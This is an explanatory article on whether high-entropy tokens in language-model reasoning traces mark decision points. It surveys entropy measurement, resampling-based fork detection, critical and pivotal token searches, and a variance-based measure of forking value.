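# High-entropy tokens in reasoning traces: do they mark where a language model decides?

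## What is a high-entropy token, and why is it called a fork?

A large language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Usually one token gets nearly all of the probability. When several tokens share it instead, the one the model writes is called a high-entropy token.

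High-entropy tokens have attracted attention since 2025 because of where they appear in reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes between a question and its final answer. In traces on mathematics problems, the high-entropy tokens include many words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where a reader would expect the argument to turn. Researchers began to call them forking tokens because they thought the reasoning could go one way or another from there. Some also reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, gains most from these tokens. Whether they mark the places where the model decides something depends partly on how a model produces text.

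### How a model writes

The starting point is the prefix: the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The network processes the prefix in a forward pass, a calculation that runs once through its layers from input to output, and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature setting. A separate procedure, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. That token is added to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. Bryn Mawr College's *20 LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the loop as two steps, computing the probability of the next token from everything before it and then sampling from that distribution.

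Given the same prefix, the network computes the same probabilities, apart from small numerical noise. The randomness comes from sampling, which happens outside the network. In ordinary generation, the sampler never goes back to change a token, and the next forward pass includes that token in its input whether its probability was 95% or 5%.

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities before one is drawn. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, the same scores give 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 at T = 0.5, which favours the most probable token more strongly. At T = 2 they give 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263, which is closer to an even split. As T approaches zero, the result is the same as greedy decoding, which skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. A 2026 lecture at the University of Washington illustrates the extremes with a deliberately silly example. Given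 the opening "The city of Paris is", greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", while sampling from the whole vocabulary produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise, nucleus sampling, limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability, such as 90%.

### Entropy at one position

Token entropy is a single number for how widely the probability spreads at one position:

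H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the whole vocabulary, and H is in nats when the logarithm is natural. The quantity −log p measures how surprising a token of probability p would be, so H is the average surprise of the next token, and it is zero when one token is certain.

For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms −p ln p are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to an entropy of about 1.03 nats. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.056, and at 0.999 and 0.001 it is about 0.008.

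Unlikely tokens contribute more to this sum than one might expect. In the 0.99/0.01 case, the 0.01 token supplies 0.046 of the 0.056 nats. A long tail of unlikely tokens can therefore make the entropy high even when one token is the clear favourite. If one token has probability 0.9 and a hundred others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is about 0.79 nats, which is higher than for the coin toss.

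An entropy figure also means little unless the temperature is given. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.85 nats at T = 0.5, 1.03 at T = 1 and 1.08 at T = 2, although the network is the same.

### Where the uncertainty sits in a reasoning trace

Most of the later work builds on a measurement in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), by Wang, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with about eight billion parameters, answer the questions of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They sampled at temperature 1, collected over a million tokens and computed the entropy at each one. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%.

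Wang and colleagues write "log" without naming a base, but later papers on the subject measure entropy in nats. In nats, 0.672 is almost exactly the entropy of a 60/40 split between two tokens. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *CreditFilter* that the chance of drawing anything other than the top token is never larger than the entropy in nats. So if Wang and colleagues also used nats, the top token had a probability of over 99% at more than half of the positions, and temperature-1 sampling hardly differed from greedy decoding there. Just under 30% of the tokens fall between Wang and colleagues' two entropy figures.

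Counting one token in five as high-entropy gives two thousand such tokens in a trace of ten thousand. If each marked a decision about how to solve the problem, the model would be making one every few words, which is reason to suspect that only some of these tokens mark such decisions.

The cut-off is also a convention. The value 0.672 is the 80th percentile of this sample, and a different model or set of problems would give a different value. Papers also differ on what share of tokens to count as high-entropy and which tokens to rank together. In their training experiments, Wang and colleagues rank the tokens of a whole batch of responses together, whereas Zhao and colleagues rank each token only against the others in its own response. When the whole batch is ranked together, a long response with generally high entropy can supply most of the selected tokens, while a low-entropy response supplies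 very few. Because "high-entropy" refers to a token's rank, the same token may qualify under one rule but not another.

Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times in their sample, then picked out the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. Many of the high-entropy tokens are words that connect one part of an argument to the next. Some signal a contrast or a change of course ("wait", "however", "unless"), others a continuation ("thus", "also") or a cause ("since", "because"). The high-entropy group also includes "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", which introduce assumptions in mathematical derivations. At the low end are word suffixes, fragments of program code and pieces of mathematical expressions, where spelling or syntax leaves little choice. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside (2026)* reports a similar split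 for an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but says more cautiously that high-entropy tokens "often coincide with candidate decision points" and that some low-entropy tokens are confident errors.

These lists show averages over many occurrences of each token, but entropy belongs to a position, as Wang and colleagues stress. Many other tokens may be plausible in place of "given" at the start of a sentence, but almost none after "in the problem we are". Entropy is also calculated before the token appears, so a high value at "wait" means that other tokens could have come up in its place. It doesn't measure what the model will do after "wait", and the entropy at the following positions may be high or low. Finally, the 100-occurrence rule keeps noise out of the averages, but it also tilts both lists towards general vocabulary by removing rarer tokens, such as the name of a theorem that matters to only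 one problem.

### Why training made single tokens interesting

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the later training stages of open language models, introduced the name for a method that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Much of current practice combines RLVR with GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct, those two have an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two correct responses more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable. Every token in a response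 has the same advantage because the program checks only the final answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, training therefore reinforces its preamble and filler just as strongly as that step.

Entropy looked like an easy way to choose which tokens to train on, because it comes straight from probabilities the model already computes. Finding out what each token contributed to the answer takes a second trained network or many extra responses. Wang and colleagues let only the top 20% of tokens by entropy contribute to each training update and reported scores that matched or beat training on all of them. That result would make sense if high-entropy tokens are where the reasoning can go right or wrong, but entropy does not measure how a token affects the answer.

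### Two meanings of "forking token"

Wang and colleagues called their high-entropy tokens forking tokens because, they say, these tokens often lead to different possible branches of the reasoning. They based the name on the two patterns above (few tokens have high entropy, and those that do tend to be connectives) and on an experiment that varied the temperature only at these tokens. The conference abstract of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* makes a stronger claim, describing the experiment as "quantitatively confirming their role as decision points in reasoning".

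The term already had another meaning, in a paper that Wang and colleagues do not cite. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. In the paper's opening example, a model is asked who the British head of state is. If it writes "The current year is 2021", it goes on to answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it answers King Charles. In a story, "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" lead to different plots. The alternative has to be probable because nearly any token would be a fork if one could replace it with an unlikely word such as "coconut". To find forks, Bigelow and colleagues had the model continue many times from each position with different next tokens, and compared the outcomes. Some of the forks looked unremarkable,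 such as an opening parenthesis in a word problem.

The definitions overlap, but a token can meet one without meeting the other. *Reasoning Pattern Matters (2025)* gives the example of a position where the candidates are "company" and "company's". An even split between them has an entropy of 0.693 nats, enough for the top 20% in the Qwen3-8B sample, but the choice changes almost nothing. If the model in the head-of-state example gives 2021 a probability of 0.9 and 2024 a probability of 0.1, the entropy is only about 0.33 nats, far too low for the top 20%, even though the whole answer depends on the year.

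Entropy limits where forks can be. Bigelow and colleagues considered only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, which means an entropy of at least 0.2 nats at that position. More than half of all tokens have an entropy below 0.01 nats, so they are ruled out. A token above 0.2 nats could be a fork, but its entropy alone is not enough to tell.

Both usages appear in the 2026 literature. Zhao and colleagues define forking tokens by their capacity to change the course of the reasoning and use entropy as a proxy for it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also follows Bigelow's definition, and gives an example in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solves a school mathematics problem about a birthday. After "There are 4 friends" the model's first choice is a comma, and the solution that follows omits the host. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for frequent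 tokens, "invited" replaced the comma and the solution was correct. They present this as an illustration, not as proof that the one token caused the difference. The example does show that forks are hard to recognize by appearance, since few readers would pick a comma as the turning point of an argument.

A *high-entropy token* is a position among the most uncertain in some set, usually the top 20%. A *forking token*, in Bigelow's sense, is a position where a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues use "forking tokens" to mean high-entropy tokens, and experiments are needed to find out how many of these are also forking tokens in Bigelow's sense.

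### What a high-entropy token might mark

These tokens became famous because people interpreted them as marking a choice of direction. For example, at the start of a sentence the model might write "suppose" and begin a proof by cases, or "since" and continue with the algebra, and the rest of the trace depends on which word it writes.

Much of the uncertainty could instead be about wording. "Thus", "so" and "therefore" can share the probability at a position even if they all lead to the same next equation. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, show that uncertainty about wording is hard to tell apart from uncertainty about the solution using entropy alone. When a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", it has chosen to use a connective, chosen "wait" as that connective, and chosen 12 over, say, 7. The entropy at each position adds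 up the uncertainty from all these kinds of choice. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its tests that fewer than one in ten of the top 30% of tokens by entropy served to plan the solution, though most planning tokens did have high entropy.

The decision may also come earlier. The network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, could commit the model to rechecking its work several tokens before "wait" appears. The entropy at "wait" would then reflect only the choice between that word and others that would do as well, such as "hmm" or "actually". Bigelow and colleagues suggest instead that a model may settle what to say only as it produces each token. In their account, people usually have some plan before they speak, so someone who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" will correct the slip, whereas a language model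 might change the story to fit "hole".

The word "decide" is awkward here because, at a true fork with odds of 60 to 40, the network computes the odds and a random draw outside it picks the branch. A high-entropy token may mark a choice of direction, a choice of wording, or the point where the text first shows something the model's computation had already settled. Even if it marks a choice of direction, it is unclear how much of that choice belongs to the model and how much to the draw.

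## How can one test whether a single token changes the answer?

Researchers can test whether a token changes the answer by resampling. They cut the trace at one position, put in an alternative token and let the model continue to a final answer. The test needs many continuations for each token, because later tokens are also sampled randomly and could change the answer by themselves. Researchers then compare how often each answer comes up with the original token and with the alternative.

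### From a trace to an outcome distribution

Bigelow and colleagues do this at every position of a response, in a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis. They start from a base path, the response the model writes under greedy decoding. At each position, they select up to ten of the most probable tokens, excluding any with a probability below 5%. For each selected token, they give the model the question, the base path up to that position and the token, and collect 30 continuations. A second language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

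The share of continuations that end in each answer is an outcome distribution. Every candidate token w at position t has its own, o(t, w). Averaging them, with the next-token probabilities as weights, gives the outcome distribution at the position as a whole:

o(t) = Σ_w p(w) · o(t, w)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If 27 of 30 continuations from the first token end in the answer 12, but only 6 of 30 from the second do, the estimated probability that the model answers 12 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 before it writes either token. This rises to 0.9 if the model writes the first token and falls to 0.2 if it writes the second.

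Bigelow and colleagues also describe weighting each continuation by its probability. Taken literally, that would count the probability twice, because sampling already produces likely continuations more often. A plain count of the answers is enough. Outcome distributions, like entropy, also depend on the sampling settings. *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, for example, samples continuations at a temperature of 0.7 in its own resampling test.

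### Two tests for forks

If the base path passes a fork, o(t) should shift abruptly and stay shifted. To look for such shifts, Bigelow and colleagues first reduce each outcome distribution to its Euclidean distance from o(0), the distribution at the start of the response. A Bayesian change-point model then divides the series of distances into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. The researchers count a response as having a change point if the estimated probability of at least one break is above 90%.

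Reducing the distribution to a distance loses some information. If the model starts certain of answer A, certainty of B and certainty of C are equally far from the start, so a later change from B to C would not show. The software also tended to find false change points in responses where little changed, because it rescaled small fluctuations to look large. Bigelow and colleagues dealt with this by tuning a noise setting by hand and adding a little random noise to each series. They chose Euclidean distance over two other measures because its results agreed best with their reading of the plots. The number of change points therefore depends partly on their judgement.

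Their second test, a survival analysis, covers tokens not on the base path. At each position, the researchers compare the outcome distribution of every alternative token with that of the base-path token. An alternative counts as changing the outcome if the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.6 for their main results. With two possible answers, that means moving at least 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of such alternatives at position t, and the survival rate S(t) is the chance of reaching t without drawing any of them.

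The formula for S(t), in both the preprint and the published conference version, does not match this description:

S(t) = 1 − Π h(t′)

The product runs over all positions up to t. Suppose that at each of 40 positions, one alternative with a probability of 5% would change the outcome. The printed formula gives a survival rate of 1 − 0.05⁴⁰, which is practically 1, and it can never fall as the response gets longer. The standard formula multiplies the chances of getting past each position:

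S(t) = Π (1 − h(t′))

In the same example this gives 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Bigelow and colleagues describe survival rates that fall as the response goes on, so they probably used the standard formula for their results and misprinted it.

### What the tests found in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran their experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models. They used 30 questions from each of seven tasks, except HotpotQA, from which they used about 18 at each of three difficulty levels. They prompted the model to think step by step on every task except the story task. Each question took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

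| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point | Average survival rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
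| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |

With so few questions, the order of the middle four tasks means little. The GSM8k figure is 8 responses out of 30, which is compatible with a true share from about 14% to 44%.

LastLetter has the highest share, but many of its change points come at the very end, because the outcome stays uncertain until the response spells out the answer. MMLU and AQuA also have many late change points. These late jumps are real, but they come from stating the answer, not from a change in the reasoning. In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most change points fall in the middle of the response.

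CoinFlip has no change points, yet its average survival rate is only 0.20. A response can keep the same likely answer from start to finish while passing many improbable alternatives that would have changed it. Across all the responses, Bigelow and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of change points and the survival rate. The survival rate is also less reliable than the change-point count, because hazards add up over the whole response. Each alternative that crosses the threshold by chance lowers the rate permanently.

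One HotpotQA question depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from the start of the response most often answer Robin Tunney, which is correct. This remains so until token 34, where the model has to name the actress and writes "Mia". Almost all continuations from there answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the outcomes were completely different. The response later makes another obvious error, claiming that Mia Sara appeared in the film in the question, but this error is not a fork because the answer has already changed.

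In this example, greedy decoding would pick "Mia", the most probable single token, even though Robin Tunney was the most common final answer. This can happen if several tokens at that position lead to Robin Tunney and split the probability between them.

In one response to an MMLU physics question, a single digit changes the answer. The model sets up a calculation that should give the correct answer, 8.9 m/s², but writes 9.8 m/s², the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The token "9" has a probability of 54% and "8" has 29%, so the entropy there is at least 0.99 nats. That would put the digit well inside the top 20% in Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B sample, although it isn't a connective.

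In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, both change points fall on opening parentheses. After "weekly consumption", the most common answer is $3,528 if the next token is "(" and $504 if it is "by". The first amount is seven times the second, so one branch probably converts days to weeks once more than the other. The correct answer, 21, was the most common at the start of the response but had disappeared before the end, so the second parenthesis only affects which wrong answer the model reaches.

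Bigelow and colleagues tested whether forks are simply improbable tokens that lead the model away from the answer it would otherwise give. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point, and many of the strongest change points fell on high-probability tokens. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the definition of o(t). Since o(t) is an average over the possible next tokens, writing a token of probability p can move at most 1 − p of the probability from some answers to others, provided that the continuations use the same sampling settings as the next-token probabilities. A token with a probability of 95% can therefore shift the outcome by at most five percentage points. The change-point model may sometimes place a break one token late. It would then flag the surname "Sara", which is presumably almost certain after "Mia", instead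 of the first name. Noise in the outcome distributions could have a similar effect. Either way, the lack of correlation is poor evidence that tokens the model is sure of can be forks.

### Are the jumps sampling noise?

Outcome distributions are estimates. If an answer has a true share of 50%, a sample of 30 continuations estimates that share with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Two neighbouring positions will typically differ by around 13 points, even if the true share has not changed. The error is smaller where several tokens pass the 5% cut-off, because each one gets its own 30 continuations. Over a few hundred positions, sampling noise alone will still produce many jumps that look like forks.

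A real fork lasts, while a chance jump usually disappears at the next position, because the researchers draw new continuations at every position. Averaging over 20 positions reduces the standard error from 9 points to about 2, so a change-point model can find a lasting shift even in noisy data. The noise is a more serious problem for detecting small shifts and for identifying exactly which token caused a change.

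*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise directly. For two questions, it drew 1,000 continuations per candidate token, divided them into separate subsets and compared the subsets' outcome distributions by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. If independent draws are the only source of difference, this distance should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations. That gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was −0.49. The distances were within 2% of what random draws alone would produce.

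With 1,000 continuations, the curves were smooth except at a few positions, where sharp changes remained. The objection is therefore right that most of the small token-to-token movement in earlier plots was noise, but some forks were real.

*Forking Fast* also proposes a way to estimate the curves with less computation. An algorithm called PELT first looks for breaks in the answer counts and divides the base path into segments at those breaks. The method then pools counts from neighbouring positions only within the same segment, giving more weight to nearer positions. It chooses its settings by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the continuations at a time and keeping the settings that best predict them.

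To test this, the researchers collected 200 continuations per candidate on 100 MMLU questions, a total of 1.77 billion tokens. They used two small models newer than GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second writes long reasoning traces, so they resampled it only once per sentence and cannot link a fork in its traces to a single token. On Llama, with 30 continuations at every fourth token, the smoothed estimates were as accurate as raw estimates from 3.3 times as many continuations. With 5 continuations, they were as accurate as raw estimates from five times as many, and with 100, smoothing did not improve accuracy.

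Most of that gain comes from the flat stretches between forks. Smoothing still helps near positions where at least 10% of the probability moves at once, but it has no advantage over the raw data when that threshold is 15%, and it is slightly worse at 20%. Testing too few positions can also, in effect, miss a fork. With 30 continuations, the error around forks rises from 0.067 when the researchers resample every fourth token to 0.159 when they resample every sixteenth.

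The paper does not report what share of questions contain a fork. The closest figures come from its tests on large forks, which used 35 questions at the 15% threshold and 21 at the 20% threshold. If these are out of the 100 questions for one model, which the paper does not specify, about a third of the questions have a position where 15% of the probability moves at once, and about a fifth have one where 20% does. Neither figure is comparable with the 43% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, which comes from a different test. A shift of 20 points is much smaller than the collapse at "Mia".

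Even with 200 continuations, some of the smaller forks could be noise. When two answers are evenly split, chance differences between neighbouring positions have a standard deviation of up to 5 points. A 10-point change is therefore only two standard deviations, which will occur by chance in a long response, while a 20-point change is four.

The outcomes also need checking. In one DeepSeek example, the fork is the point where continuations stop reaching any answer, but the researchers capped that model's continuations at 1,536 tokens, which may have produced the fork. Their method also understates uncertainty. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the development questions, and the researchers recommend using the point estimates alone. Silico, an autonomous AI agent made by Goodfire, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.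 The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

Two other search methods from late 2024 use only the correctness of the final answer. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) start from a wrong solution and look for the token that made it fail. They run 64 continuations after each token and count how many reach the correct answer. The critical token is the first one after which none of the 64 succeeds, provided that the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In their main example, the model writes "owed" while solving a word problem, and none of the continuations reaches the correct answer. Replacing "owed" with "paid" makes the model much more likely to solve the problem.

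Lin and colleagues found a critical token in all 100 wrong solutions they sampled from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. They treat this as evidence that critical tokens exist, but the rule would identify one in almost any wrong solution. Once a solution has stated a wrong answer, hardly any continuation will succeed, so some token has to be the first with no successful continuations.

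Replacing the token gives better evidence. The researchers blocked the critical token and made the model choose another in its place. About 30% of the continuations then reached the correct answer, compared with none when the critical token stayed, which is true by definition. They also report that with 64 attempts, the model solved over 90% of the problems at least once. This measure is lenient, because a success rate of 3.5% per attempt is enough to reach 90%.

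A critical token is not necessarily a forking token in Bigelow's sense, because Lin and colleagues set no minimum probability for the replacement. If the model gives "owed" a probability of 98%, the alternatives share the other 2%, so ordinary sampling would rarely pick one. The same issue arises with whole sentences. *Thought Branches* reports that sentences inserted from outside have smaller and less stable effects than ones the model generates itself.

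Lin and colleagues found that critical tokens differed from the tokens human annotators had labelled as errors in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. In MATH, 56 of the 100 critical tokens came before the labelled error and 31 came after it. So a solution can become almost impossible to rescue before it contains a visible mistake, and a model can sometimes still correct a mistake it has already made.

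Critical tokens also don't look much like the words on Wang and colleagues' high-entropy list. Numbers and mathematical operators account for 45 of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K and 56 in MATH. Function words, the category that includes most connectives, account for 18 and 23, respectively. The comparison is only suggestive, since mathematical solutions contain many numbers and operators anyway.

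The position of a critical token can also depend on chance. If the true success rate after a token is 1%, there is about a 50% chance that all 64 continuations will fail. If the success rate falls gradually from 5% to zero, any of several tokens could be the first with no successful continuations. The 30% success rate after replacement suggests that many of the drops were sharper than that.

The search would miss a token that cuts the success rate from 90% to 10%, since some continuations still succeed. It also finds at most one token per solution and none in correct solutions, which can contain forks where the model happened to sample a good token. It requires generating an average of about 580,000 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH solution. For training, Lin and colleagues approximated the search by fine-tuning one model on correct solutions and another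 on wrong ones, then comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to each token.

### Pivotal token search

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper on a model with 14 billion parameters, describes pivotal token search, which looks for single tokens that raise or lower the chance of a correct answer by at least a set threshold. The search first estimates that chance at the beginning and the end of a response. If the two estimates differ by at least the threshold, it splits the response in half, estimates the chance at the midpoint and treats each half the same way. It stops splitting a segment when the change across it is below the threshold or the segment is a single token. For a response of 1,000 tokens with one abrupt change, the search takes about a dozen estimates, compared with a thousand for one that tests every position.

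This saving means that the search can miss pivotal tokens. If the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.3 within the same segment, the two ends match and the search skips both changes. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves in nearly one direction. When it does, the change over a segment is at least as large as the change at any token inside it, so the search doesn't skip a segment that contains a pivotal token. They also say that it finds only pivotal tokens, which would be true if the success rates were exact. But the rates are estimates, and a chance difference between two of them can look like a pivotal token. Abdin and colleagues also restricted the search to questions that the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions, so the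 search misses the few that occur there.

Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one algebra example, Phi-4 can multiply both sides of an equation by the denominators one at a time or cross-multiply. It reaches the correct answer more reliably when it cross-multiplies, but both methods are valid, so checking the solution for errors would not identify this token.

Abdin and colleagues used the search to build training data. Each example has a prefix and two possible next tokens, one that raises the success rate and one that lowers it, and the training makes the first more probable relative to the second. After this stage, Phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 47.3 to 53.6, and its MATH score rose from 77.1 to 80.5. They do not report a comparison with training on other tokens from the same responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing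 pivotal tokens.

Neither of these searches would find the second parenthesis in the GSM8k problem if both branches almost never reach the correct answer, because the success rate stays near zero even though the answer changes from $504 to $3,528. Forking Paths Analysis finds this fork because it tracks every answer. However, it leaves out alternative tokens with a probability below 5%, which may be numerous enough to matter together. All three methods also miss changes in the reasoning that leave the distribution of answers the same, such as a choice between two equally reliable proofs.

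Abdin and colleagues illustrate pivotal tokens with GPT-4o's response to a problem from MATH. They ran 529 continuations after every token. The success rate was 0.31 at the start, rose by at least 0.2 when the model wrote "negative" and fell by at least 0.2 when it later wrote "(a)". Many other tokens in the response were less probable than "negative" but made little difference to the outcome.

We can estimate the entropy at both positions from the probabilities they give. At the first, "negative" had a probability of 0.31 and "product" had 0.66, so the entropy was at least 0.74 nats. At the second, "(a)" had 0.12 and "(b)" had 0.88, so it was about 0.37 nats. By Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.672, which comes from a different model, "negative" would count as a high-entropy token and "(a)" would not.

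## How much of the uncertainty about the answer sits at high-entropy tokens?

In *CreditFilter*, Zhao and colleagues examine whether the tokens that matter to the answer usually have high entropy, which the two tokens in GPT-4o's solution can't show. They define a measure of how much each token matters to the answer, prove that the measure's values add up to a fixed total, and estimate high-entropy tokens' share of that total.

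### Dividing up the uncertainty

The measure is based on the success probability V, the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given prefix. V changes as the response grows and ends at 1 or 0. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated V after every token of a response that Qwen3-4B wrote to an AIME problem. V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

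V before a token is the average of its possible values after the token, weighted by each token's probability, so the possible jumps average zero. In the resampling example, the answer 12 starts with a probability of 0.69. The token with a probability of 0.7 raises the answer's probability by 0.21, and the one with a probability of 0.3 lowers it by 0.49. These changes cancel because 0.7 × 0.21 equals 0.3 × 0.49. The averaging also limits how often a response can recover. From V = 0.16, it can reach 0.80 at most one time in five, because more frequent recoveries would push the average above 0.16.

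Let δ_t be the jump at position t, V₁ the success probability at the start, and R the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the jumps in a response add up to R − V₁. Squaring this sum gives the square of every jump, plus products of jumps at different positions. The products average zero because the later jump averages zero whatever the earlier one was. Only the squares remain:

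Σ E[δ_t²] = E[(R − V₁)²] = V₁(1 − V₁)

The total is the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 if the model solves the problem half of the time and 0.09 if it solves it 90% of the time. The total is therefore fixed for each problem, and the tokens' contributions add up to it on average over all the responses the model could write. The sum for any one response can be higher or lower.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a two-token response in which each token is a fair coin toss and only the second determines whether the answer is correct. Both tokens have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The first leaves V, the probability of a correct answer, at 0.5, and the second moves it to 0 or 1, so the second accounts for all of the 0.25 variance in correctness.

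### Forking value

The forking value ν of a position is the average squared jump there, or equivalently the variance of V over the possible next tokens. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. If both draws produce the same token, the difference is zero, so only pairs of different tokens contribute. This splits the forking value into two factors:

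ν = C × κ

The fork probability, C, is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. It equals 1 − Σp², so calculating it requires only the next-token probabilities the model has already computed. The fork consequence, κ, is half the average squared difference in V between two draws that differ. Estimating κ requires resampling.

The factors can move in opposite directions, as three positions with two possible tokens each show:

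| Position | Probabilities | Success after each token | Entropy (nats) | C | κ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 0.5 / 0.5 | same for both | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two methods | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| A rare mistake | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.056 | 0.0198 | 0.405 | 0.008 |

The choice between synonyms and the choice between methods have the same entropy, but only the choice of method affects the answer. The rare mistake has more than twice the consequence of the choice of method, but its forking value is about eleven times smaller because the sampler draws the bad token only 1% of the time.

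Entropy sets an upper limit on forking value. V lies between 0 and 1, so a squared difference can't exceed 1 and κ can't exceed one half. C is never larger than the entropy in nats. To see why, note that entropy is the average of −ln p. Because −ln is a convex function, this average is at least −ln of the average p. The average p is Σp², or 1 − C, and −ln(1 − C) is at least C. Together these give:

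ν ≤ C/2 ≤ H/2

A token with an entropy of 0.01 nats therefore has a forking value of at most 0.005. No such token can be a major fork by itself, but many of them could matter together. Fifty tokens at 0.005 would use up a budget of 0.25, and a long trace has thousands of low-entropy tokens. How much they contribute in practice has to be measured.

### Measuring it on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions or write long reasoning traces. The model answered 288 mathematics problems eight times each at temperature 1 and got 13.7% of the answers right. The researchers ranked the tokens of each response by entropy, leaving out formatting markers, and picked 24 positions at random from ten bands covering the top 80% of the ranking. They tested 7,056 positions in 294 correct responses and 16,128 in 672 wrong ones, some of which came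 from a second round of answers to the same problems.

At each position, the model generated eight continuations from each of four tokens: the one in the response and its three most probable alternatives. A program checked the answers.

Eight continuations give a poor estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 8, or 0.031. Even the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens in correct responses had an average forking value of only 0.004, so the variance of the raw success rates would have been mostly noise. The researchers instead used pairs of continuations from the same branch. The share of pairs in which both answers are correct is an unbiased estimate of the squared success rate, and they put this estimate into the variance formula. The result is still very noisy for a single position and can even be negative, but the errors cancel out in an average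 over many positions.

In correct responses, the top 10% of tokens by entropy accounted for half of the forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong responses, the top 20% accounted for 63%. On average, a token in the top 20% of a correct response had eight or nine times the forking value of a token in the remaining 80%. About a third of the uncertainty about the answer was settled at tokens outside the top 20%.

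At the most uncertain 2.5% of positions, the four tokens cover only 69% of the probability in correct responses and 48% in wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured more thoroughly on 400 correct and 400 wrong responses, from problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. At each position, they branched on two to six of the most probable tokens and on two random draws from the rest. They ran 48 continuations from each branch, 3.58 million in total. This time, the top 20% held 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones.

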